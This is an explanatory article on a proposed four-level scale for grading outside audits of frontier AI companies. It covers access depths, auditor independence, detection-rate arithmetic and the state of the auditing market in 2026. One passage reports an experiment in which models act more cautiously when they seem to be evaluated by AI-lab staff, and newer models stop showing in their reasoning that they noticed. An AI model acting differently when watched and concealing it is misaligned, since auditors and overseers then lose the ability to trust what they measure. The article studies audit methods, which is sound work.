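# AI assurance levels: from basic third-party testing to treaty-grade verification

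## What an AI assurance level is

An AI assurance level, or AAL, is a grade for an outside audit of an AI company. It measures how much confidence the audit's conclusions deserve, which depends on how much the auditors could examine for themselves rather than accept on the company's word. The best-developed scale has four grades. At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks testing one system through an interface. AAL-4 is for verification that rival governments could rely on even if each expected the other to cheat. When the scale was published, its designers considered AAL-4 infeasible.

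The scale is meant for a common situation. An AI company announces a new model and reports that outside experts tested it and found no serious danger. A hospital thinking of buying the model, an insurer setting a premium, or a government writing a safety rule has to decide how much to rely on that report. That depends on who did the checking, what they saw, and what they took on trust. They might have spent three weeks sending prompts to a test version, or two years with free access to the company's records. Both could lead to the same one-sentence summary, and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which happened.

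Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed the four grades in January 2026, in a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage, the institute's founding executive director, previously advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He discussed why he left OpenAI in a Lawfare conversation (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). AVERI doesn't sell audits. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage describes it as a think tank and suggests that startups or existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could do the audits.

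At that point AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of operations. Fortune lists the AI Underwriting Company among its funders, along with current and former non-executive employees of leading AI companies. Insurers need audits to price AI risk, so at least one funder has a commercial interest in the spread of auditing. That interest matters more when reading AVERI's case for more auditing than when judging whether the scale makes sense.

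### Audit, evaluation, verification and access

Brundage and his co-authors describe the levels using a few ordinary words in narrow senses. An *evaluation* measures or characterizes a property of an AI system or of the organization that runs it, such as how many hacking exercises a model can solve. *Verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true, for example that a company used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. An *audit*, which normally includes both, is a systematic, evidence-based examination of a company's systems and practices by a qualified outside party with access to non-public information. A professor who tests a chatbot through its public website may run an excellent evaluation, but it isn't an audit because it uses only what the public can see.

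Verification alone can be nearly worthless, because a company can choose what it claims. If it claims only to have considered safety before a release, an auditor can confirm that and nobody learns anything. The paper therefore recommends that auditors compare a company with laws and good industry practice as well as with its own statements. It acknowledges that existing laws contain few substantive standards. They mostly require a company to have some safety policy, which may or may not have to be detailed.

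Access to the model comes in three depths:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- **Gray-box access** adds some internals and records, such as samples of internal logs or the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought).
- **White-box access** covers everything, including the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model.

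The terms "black-box" and "gray-box" are imprecise here. The framework describes AAL-1 as black-box access, but it also calls for AAL-1 auditors to get chains of thought and logits (the raw scores behind each word the model chooses), which its glossary classes as gray-box. A contract that specifies only "black-box access" could provide less than AAL-1 requires. Listing each item the auditor will get is safer. The list should also cover more than the model, since an auditor may need compute records, incident reports, minutes of decisions and time with the staff who made those decisions.

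In a December 2025 survey of practice, most outside evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary user, and companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used.

### A grade for the audit

An assurance level describes how rigorously a company was audited, so a company audited at AAL-3 is not necessarily safer than one audited at AAL-1. An auditor who has spent two years inside a company with access to everything might conclude, with high assurance, that its safeguards are very poor. Another company might have excellent safeguards but only an AAL-1 audit, which would give its customers weak evidence that the safeguards work.

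The paper makes this point too, but its sample conclusions are all favorable because the auditor and company work together, and the company gets a chance to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable, but a public that sees only favorable conclusions, at whatever level, may well start treating the level as a safety score. A usable audit statement needs to give at least the finding, the level and the scope together. The scope matters most at AAL-1, where the audit covers one system and supports very little about anything else the company runs.

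It is also somewhat unclear whose confidence the level measures. The paper defines it in one place as the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, and in the glossary as the confidence that a skeptical third party can have. These differ whenever the third party doesn't trust the auditor. The glossary definition is the useful one for a buyer or a foreign government.

### The four levels

The table gives the scale as set out in January 2026. Each level includes all the access that lower levels provide.

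| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost | Predicted readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, chains of thought, some internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access, safety documentation, samples of logs, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
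| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with early investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, short-notice inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or a flaw in long-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with early investment |

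The authors attached "very high uncertainty" to the costs and said it was uncertain how ready the top two levels were. They thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult to achieve at the time of writing. They still recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these systems.

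One cost figure covers both AAL-3 and AAL-4, which is hard to believe because AAL-4 adds several audit teams with no shared dependencies, destructive testing of hardware samples for tampering, and regular unannounced inspections. The figure is probably a lower bound for AAL-4. Automation may lower costs, but according to the paper, auditors may also want more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

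The paper dates AAL-1 to "now" on the basis of a small number of cases. One of the first it counts is a 2025 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The paper also says that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, doesn't exist yet. The two statements seem to conflict, probably because AAL-1 is a borderline case. The paper concedes that some other fields wouldn't accept so light an engagement as an audit.

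The differences between levels are easiest to see with a single claim. Suppose a company states that it has disclosed every large training run it has carried out.

At AAL-1, the auditor receives written statements from the company about how it trains its models. The auditor has almost no way to find out if those statements are false, and can honestly report little more than that the company made them. At AAL-2, the auditor also gets samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power, and can look for contradictions between them. That would catch sloppy bookkeeping, but not a run that someone had carefully kept out of the records. The paper lists undisclosed runs among the things AAL-2 can't detect.

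AAL-3 adds compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power so that any gap would show, and cryptographic evidence of where the records came from. The auditor can then conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size, provided nobody has tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to remove that condition. The hardware itself would produce signed statements about what it was running, separate teams would check them, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting computing power that the company had left out. In principle, this would reveal even fairly small hidden runs.

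The big step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, an audit can find mistakes, negligence and gaps between policy and practice. From AAL-3 up, auditors also look for deliberate deception. Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem," after the carmaker whose diesel vehicles ran software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An auditor who assumes good faith will pass a car like that. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, but the authors don't think a very skeptical party would rely on it when the stakes are very high, so they argue for a fourth level.

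### Where the scale comes from

The lower half of the scale, AAL-1 and AAL-2, is based on two strengths of assurance that accountants have long offered. For *limited* assurance, they make fewer checks and report only that they found nothing to suggest the figures are wrong. For *reasonable* assurance, the standard for a company's annual accounts, they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair. AAL-1 takes its name from limited assurance, and AAL-2 is meant to correspond to reasonable assurance. The sample conclusions are worded to match, with the AAL-1 auditor reporting no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, and the AAL-2 auditor reporting that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed it had followed its release procedure.

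Even reasonable assurance doesn't guarantee against fraud, although much of the public believes it does. Accountants call this misunderstanding the expectations gap. Listing what the auditor didn't check alongside the grade is one way to narrow it.

Computer security has a longer scale. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems and smart cards, defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, a laboratory tests whether the product's security functions work as documented. By EAL4, it also studies the design and at least some of the source code, and EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. Here too, the level indicates how deeply the product was checked. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002 and kept issuing security patches for it for years. The laboratory judges a product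 against security claims written beforehand, so a high EAL for modest claims may not mean much, and the same will be true of AALs.

Governments that recognize one another's Common Criteria certificates generally do so only up to EAL2. If friendly states are that cautious about each other's laboratories when the product is a firewall, it would be hard to certify an AI company in a way that rival states would accept, as the top of the AI scale requires.

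The authors took the idea for AAL-4 from arms control because "very high assurance" has no settled meaning in auditing. In arms control, an inspecting state assumes that the other side will exploit any gap it can find. They intend AAL-4 for a possible agreement between the United States and China on baseline safety and security standards, and add that it could become necessary for domestic regulation too if AI grows dangerous enough.

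Graded assurance is old, then, and so is the distinction between error and fraud. AI assurance levels are new in putting an accountant's light review and an arms inspector's suspicion on one scale, and in applying that scale to a whole company whose products may change from week to week. A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. An AI company has many models at once, some of them only for internal use, and a correct finding about one can mislead people about the rest (called an abstraction error). The upper levels therefore cover the company's hardware and decision-making as well as its models, and certification is supposed to lapse automatically when something important changes. The rules on auditors' independence also become stricter at higher levels.

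The scale is not yet a finished standard. The paper that proposes the levels calls them preliminary sketches and recommends creating an oversight body for AI auditors that would specify them more rigorously. Until that happens, two competent auditors could disagree about whether an audit reached AAL-2, and no one would have the authority to settle it. The paper also deals mainly with companies that keep their model weights private, and only part of the scheme applies to models that anyone can download.

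The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already uses the abbreviation AAL for "authenticator assurance level," a grade for how securely a person logs in to a computer system. Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator are also a separate classification. A contract or statute that refers to "AAL-2" should therefore spell out the full name, identify the January 2026 paper and state the access and checks required.

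## Choosing a level for a claim

The sensible way to choose an assurance level for a contract is to start by stating the exact claim. The next questions are who will rely on the claim, how a mistake would harm them, whether the claim covers one system or the whole company, whether the audit has to rule out honest error or deliberate deception, and, last, what the audit would cost.

### From the claim to the level

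"Our safeguards are effective" is hard to audit because it's unclear what would count against it. A claim is much easier to audit if it names a system, a configuration, a harm and a date, such as "the version on sale since 1 March, with its filters on, gives a trained chemist no reliable help in making a nerve agent." *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposed the levels, notes that companies have mostly not made claims specific enough to verify, so whoever commissions the audit may have to write the claim. The paper sorts the relevant harms into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. An audit of one group doesn't support conclusions about the others.

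How much a mistake matters depends on who relies on the claim. A small firm choosing a writing assistant can switch suppliers if the report is wrong. An insurer that has covered a thousand such firms could have to pay them all at once, and a government that eased its own precautions because a rival had promised to do the same might be unable to undo the damage. These readers also differ in how much they trust the company. Some audits help a buyer or investor make a private decision, while others must make a promise believable between parties who distrust each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that a single standard for both would be too weak where trust is lowest or needlessly burdensome elsewhere.

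A claim that sounds as if it is about one product may be about everything the company does. To check the claim "We run nothing more dangerous than what we sell," an auditor needs a complete list of what the company runs, including anything it would rather not show. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and it is hard because small actions can matter a great deal. For example, an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick. Claims that something exists nowhere in the company therefore tend to need a higher level than claims about how one product behaves. AAL-1 is useful for a company-wide claim only if the company does little besides develop the audited system.

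The risk of deception depends largely on what the company would gain by it. A company has little reason to fake an accuracy test if its customers will discover the truth within a week, but a strong reason to hide a training run that breaks an agreement. If the main concern is that the company might lie about a claim, the claim needs at least AAL-3, because auditors assume good faith up to AAL-2.

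Once the claim has a level, the buyer can ask whether the assurance is worth the price, which runs from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million a year. If it isn't, or if nobody can yet deliver that level, the honest course is to narrow the claim rather than keep it and buy a cheaper audit. For example, an auditor who can't establish that a company has no undisclosed training runs can still report that several months of sampled records showed no sign of one, which readers can see is a weaker claim.

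The table applies this to four claims adapted from the sample conclusions in the January 2026 paper. The people relying on them are illustrative.

| Claim | Who might rely on it | Scope | What the audit must rule out | Lowest suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system gives no reliable help with novel cyberattacks under standard tests | A business customer | One system | Obvious dangers and glaring mistakes | AAL-1 |
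| The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure for this model | An insurer | One system and the decisions around it | Negligence and selective reporting | AAL-2 |
| No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | A national regulator | Whole company | Most deliberate concealment | AAL-3 |
| The company obeys agreed limits on retraining models for dangerous capabilities | A rival government | Whole company | Concealment by a determined, well-funded opponent | AAL-4 |

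### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part of a company misleads people about the whole. They don't assign each kind to a level, so the levels given here are inferred from what they expect auditors to examine.

Suppose an auditor spends a month on a company's public chatbot and finds it well controlled. The company also runs an internal coding agent, built on a stronger model with fewer filters, that can change the company's own software. The auditor's report is accurate, but a reader who assumes the chatbot is typical will miss the greater risk from the coding agent. This is called *portfolio blindness*, and it can happen without bad faith because the public product is the easiest to examine. AAL-2 begins to address it, since the auditor may examine several key systems, but the audit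 still misses problems outside that sample. At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default.

*Configuration drift* is a change in settings that makes an audit out of date. For example, an auditor might test an assistant that can only answer questions, and two weeks later the company lets it browse the web and send email. The model is the same, but the test results no longer describe what customers use. Evaluators already face similar problems. Brundage and colleagues report that overloaded providers sometimes swap in weaker models without notice, and that updates in the middle of a test can invalidate earlier results. AAL-2 is the first level to deal with drift, because the auditor has to confirm that the audited system is the one the company has deployed. AAL-3 extends the monitoring over several years.

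Parts that are safe one at a time can also be unsafe together. A user who wants to break into a computer network can split the job into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. Each conversation and account may look acceptable, yet the user ends up with the whole plan. Academic researchers demonstrated this kind of attack before it turned up in real misuse. Assessing parts separately can also overstate risk, since strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities at low risk. AAL-1 partly addresses this problem because the auditor tests the system with its filters on and off, not just the bare model. Catching an attack spread over many accounts requires examining how the company monitors its whole platform, which begins at AAL-2.

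The remaining error is to judge a company's security by its public interface alone. A company may protect that interface with strict logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while keeping its model weights on a storage system that hundreds of employees can reach. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards, so an audit of only the interface would rate the company far too highly. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had AI research secrets stolen, and they think there are probably many more cases the public doesn't know about. AAL-2 can expose basic security failures, but AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors directly check every important part of a company's information security.

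### What a clean report is worth

An auditor who breaks through a safeguard in an afternoon has shown that it is weak. A clean report is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong or a better attacker might have succeeded. The report's value depends on how often the audit would have caught a real problem.

The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers comes from a real audit. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before the audit, that the company has a serious problem, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. Call that prior chance *p*, and call the share of serious problems that the audit catches *d*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

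P(problem | clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that there is a problem and the audit misses it. The denominator adds the chance that there is no problem, which gives the total chance of a clean report. For example, if 100 of 1,000 such companies have a serious problem, an audit that catches 30% of problems finds 30 of them and gives clean reports to the other 970 companies. Of those 970, 70 (7.2%) have a problem.

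| Share of serious problems the audit catches | Chance of a serious problem after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 5%, because the company conceals them | 9.5% |

The last row shows why the question of deception should be settled before the question of cost. If concealment cuts detection to 5%, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem only from 10% to 9.5%. A mix of open and hidden problems is more realistic. If companies concealed half of all serious problems, an audit that caught 60% of the open ones and 5% of the hidden ones would catch 32.5% overall, and a clean report would leave a 7.0% chance of a problem.

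The formula also gives the share of serious problems an audit must catch. To reduce the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 5%, the audit must catch about 53% of them. Reducing it from 10% to 1% requires catching about 91%, and reducing it from 30% to 1% requires about 98%.

With the same numbers, raising detection from 30% to 60% catches a serious problem in 3 more of every 100 audits. If the deeper audit costs $500,000 more, a rough estimate is that it pays for itself when a missed problem would cost more than about $17 million, provided somebody acts on the finding.

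### Nobody has measured the detection rates

Nobody can yet put real values of *d* into the formula. Brundage and colleagues define the levels by an audit's time, access and methods. They list the kinds of problem each level should catch, but give no figure for how often it would catch them. An AAL-2 audit might find 60% of serious problems, or 20%, or even fewer than an AAL-1 audit by a more skillful team. This is the scale's main weakness as a guide to choosing a level, because what matters most to the reader is how many serious problems an audit finds, and the difference between levels could be large or small.

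Access may not be a good stand-in for detection. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He was criticizing a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, not discussing the assurance levels, but his point applies to any scale that grades audits partly by access. The levels partly address this by requiring interviews with staff, but that requirement still concerns what auditors are given rather than what they detect.

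Detection rates may also change while the inputs stay the same. Krywko describes an experiment, reported in August 2026 by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer did. An auditor with the same three weeks and access might therefore catch fewer problems in next year's model, and the report would still carry the same assurance level.

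A defender of the scale could reply that accounting standards began the same way. Accountants graded their assurance by the work they did and the evidence they gathered, and investors relied on them even though nobody had measured what share of errors they caught. The reply is partly right, because nobody can compare auditors' results until auditors describe their work in common terms, and the levels at least supply those terms.

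But accounting is only a partly reassuring precedent. Modern financial auditing emerged in the nineteenth century, yet the United States didn't create a body to inspect the auditors of public companies until 2002, after Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that audits have a weak track record at detecting deliberate fraud. Accounting has also had plenty of feedback, because an auditor's mistakes can come to light when a company runs out of money. A weakness in an AI system might stay hidden for years, or first become obvious in a disaster.

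Two of the remedies that Brundage and colleagues propose would begin to fill the gap. An oversight body could have a separate auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Researchers could also measure inter-rater reliability, which is how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The paper recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund this kind of analysis and publish the results.

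Two auditors with the same blind spot can agree and still miss the same problems. Repeat audits could still give a first estimate of what share of problems auditors catch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two auditors working independently each find ten problems at a company, and six of the problems are on both lists. Each has found six of the other's ten, which suggests that each catches about 60% of the problems there. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17 problems, of which they have found 14 between them. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too optimistic if both auditors tend to find the same easy problems, and it can't account for problems that the company has hidden from both.

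A better test for concealment would be to have people try to cheat. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to forge hardware evidence, bypass monitoring and set up secret systems, as part of the research needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4. If twelve teams tried and the auditors caught nine, that would give a crude but measured estimate of how often auditors would catch a deceptive company.

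### The recommended minimum

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest one possible definition of a "leading" company as one that, within the past year, produced a system within three months of the best at the time. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives the timeframe for the AAL-2 goal as "within a year," but the original recommendation has no date.

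They went no further because the top two levels weren't yet feasible and they thought the choice depended on too many factors to settle so early. They also thought that requiring more than auditors can supply encourages auditors to produce poor audits. Even a low requirement might lead a small startup to give up on launching a product if it can't manage an AAL-1 audit. They want later decisions to draw on pilots and better estimates of how many competent auditors there are.

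The recommendation is based on how advanced a company's systems are, so it doesn't determine which level a particular claim needs. A leading company with an AAL-2 audit has met the goal, but that audit can't support a claim that the company has no undisclosed training runs. A customer of the same company who only wants to know how one model performs on standard tests for dangerous capabilities may need no more than AAL-1.

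*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* raises the more practical objection that AVERI leaves open who will perform the audits and on what basis. The article calls for audits that are economical, free of political influence and financed independently of the audited companies. Choosing the right level doesn't solve any of these problems, and a company that picks and pays its own auditor can weaken an audit at any level.

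## Choosing auditors and paying them

An auditor who hopes to be rehired by the same company has a reason to write a lenient report. This is a problem at every level, but it is worse from AAL-3 up, where the audit has to catch deliberate deception, because a company that would deceive its auditor might also try to buy a favorable report. The independence rules therefore become stricter as the levels rise.

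### What each level asks of the auditor

At AAL-1, auditors have to disclose their conflicts of interest, such as shares in the company, a consulting contract or a job offer. Disclosure lets readers discount the report, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also includes this disclosure in the minimum that evaluators should give their readers.

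One of the four requirements AAL-2 adds is that the auditor be accredited, which should keep out firms that lack the skills. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. This program did not exist when they proposed it, so on a strict reading nobody could have carried out an AAL-2 audit at the time. A contract signed before an accrediting body exists should state which qualifications will count instead.

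AAL-2 also calls for a waiting time, or cooling-off period, when people move between the company and the auditor. Without one, a former employee could judge work they had helped with, and an auditor might go easy on a future employer. Because few people have the necessary skills, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. To keep lead auditors from becoming a front for subcontractors who do all the real work, they suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

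Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. This is difficult because many experts on frontier AI own such shares, and former employees of a private company may not be able to sell theirs at short notice.

The third AAL-2 requirement is varied revenue, so that an auditor can afford to lose a client. In other fields, a client typically counts as too important once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Either limit would be hard to meet in AI auditing. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor that worked only for those six, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from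 each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher threshold. Auditors could also take on smaller AI companies as clients.

Finally, AAL-2 auditors disclose their terms of engagement. If contracts are secret, a company can approach several auditors and hire the one that accepts the narrowest scope.

At AAL-3, the auditor's pay must come from a source other than the audited company. A fixed fee from the company isn't enough, because the auditor may still believe that the next contract depends on the findings. An oversight body also receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself, which would expose an auditor who skipped work or published a summary much more favorable than the full report.

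AAL-4 requires several separately chosen teams that don't depend on the same people or tools. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three teams has a 10% chance of being bribed, threatened or fooled. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If the teams share one piece of monitoring software, a single flaw could cause all three to fail, and the extra teams would add little protection.

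The January paper's summary table calls for several audit teams, but its longer description allows "one or more" lead auditors, so an AAL-4 agreement should specify the number. The authors also expect governments to take part, because private auditors can't enforce a treaty or see national security information on their own authority. The staff may need security clearances and may have to come from more than one country.

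### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators already have a common standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. Eight organizations, including AVERI, METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the forum in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate, and prohibits payment that depends on the results. Evaluators must be free to choose their own methods and measures of success. Their reports should state who did the work, what it covered, and what limits the company placed on access and publication.

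AEF-1 covers the terms on which evaluators work, so it complements the assurance levels. A three-week test through an interface could meet it in full and still be only an AAL-1 audit. AEF-1 is a sensible minimum for a contract at any level. However, evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, and the forum's members overlap heavily with the group that wrote the assurance levels. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the forum, belongs to both.

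### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

The best evidence that these rules matter comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid those auditors.

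Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, they caught only 12% of the violators, and at least 56% of the plants with clean reports exceeded the limit.

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate teams then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. The researchers introduced the reforms together, so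 the experiment can't show how much each one would have achieved alone.

Central payment should carry over to AI fairly well, since it doesn't require a large market. Random assignment is harder because AI has only a handful of evaluators and large clients, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants to share among its auditors. With three qualified auditors, each company would soon have worked with all of them. The evaluators also specialize. SecureBio, for example, works on biological risks, and Apollo Research mainly on deception by models. A random draw could easily pick an auditor with the wrong skills. Drawing separately within each specialty would avoid this, but each may have only one or two candidates.

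Back-checks of AI audits are possible but would be less conclusive than in Gujarat, where the second team measured the same kind of pollution against the same numerical limit. Two AI auditors can honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. Back-checks would be most useful for narrow findings, such as whether the company followed its release procedure or whether rerunning a test gives the reported score.

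The fall in pollution is the result least certain to have an equivalent in AI auditing. The regulator in Gujarat could punish factories for exceeding a fixed limit, but an AI company in a voluntary scheme may face no penalty beyond embarrassment after an accurate and damning report.

### Should licensed private firms do the checking?

Gujarat kept its private auditors and changed who chose and paid them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants to give private auditors a much larger role in AI. He proposes that governments set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license "independent verification organizations" to certify that AI developers meet them. Developers who chose to join would get partial protection from liability. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023, in which the private regulators could also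 impose their own penalties.

One argument for a licensing system is that a government agency may take years to write a detailed rule, while AI companies can change their products several times in that period. The agency also has to compete with those companies for staff. Under this system, elected officials would still decide how much risk to accept, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests, and one whose clients kept missing the standard could lose its license. Freedman hopes this would "insulate the facts" from the political choices.

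Most safety expertise is currently inside the AI companies, but a growing market with steady demand for outside checks could also draw engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers into an independent profession. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would have outside experts evaluate companies' safety frameworks.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that finance has already tried this. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bundles. If an agency wouldn't give the top grade, the bank could hire a more lenient one. The government had certified these agencies, but a strict agency would have lost customers at once, while the penalties for lax ratings were years away and never large enough to threaten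 a firm's survival.

Customers might not correct the problem. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they might be inside if it catches fire. Scholl points out that some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, because developers could then concentrate on features and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, is a more mixed precedent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that the firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. It also overlooked signs of fraud. Its clients then left, as they should when an auditor's reputation fails, but Enron's employees had already lost their jobs and pensions. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency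 exchange, were fined only $745,000. AI has even fewer evaluators to spare, so a threat to revoke an evaluator's license might not be very credible.

Scholl's argument is convincing against any system in which the developer picks its own verifier. His case against random assignment as a fix is weaker. He says it would remove the competition that was supposed to produce better tests, but verifiers could still compete to find problems if those that scored well on back-checks received a larger share of the assignments, much as Gujarat's auditors earned more for accuracy. This would only work if somebody could measure the verifiers' accuracy, which nobody has yet done for AI audits.

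Even an honest verifier can be useless if the law requires them to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Who audits the auditors

The credit-rating agencies had government approval, so a license alone isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body that would keep inspecting auditors after accrediting them. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors in the US.

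The AI version would set standards, check whether auditors met them, publish analysis of the market, and fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. A government would have final approval of its standards. Because it would remain outside the civil service, it could pay more than government salaries, which matters when the people it needs could work for an AI company. It could also order repeat audits, much like Gujarat's back-checks.

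The body could come under the influence of the people it oversees. Brundage and colleagues propose funding it from several sources and filling a significant share of its board with people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled it. This could work among allies, but at AAL-4, rival governments would probably have to agree on who chooses the board before they could agree on anything the board approved.

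### The market in October 2026

Few organizations audit frontier AI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to increase the number of auditors, since many already have the technical skills.

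The risk of being sued may discourage new auditors from entering the market. If a critical report hurt a client's share price, the auditor could face a lawsuit for far more than its fee. Auditors might reasonably refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which most need checking. Brundage and colleagues propose a limited legal protection, or safe harbor, for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as somebody remains liable for any harm.

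The conflict-of-interest rules got their first prominent test in September 2026, when Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator," an outside assessor who works inside the AI company with access close to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

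Accenture also sells services alongside Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Their minimum conditions were that AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes what seems to be the same letter, which by then had more than 200 signatories. The signatories also wanted evaluators to control what they publish, and companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety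 staff.

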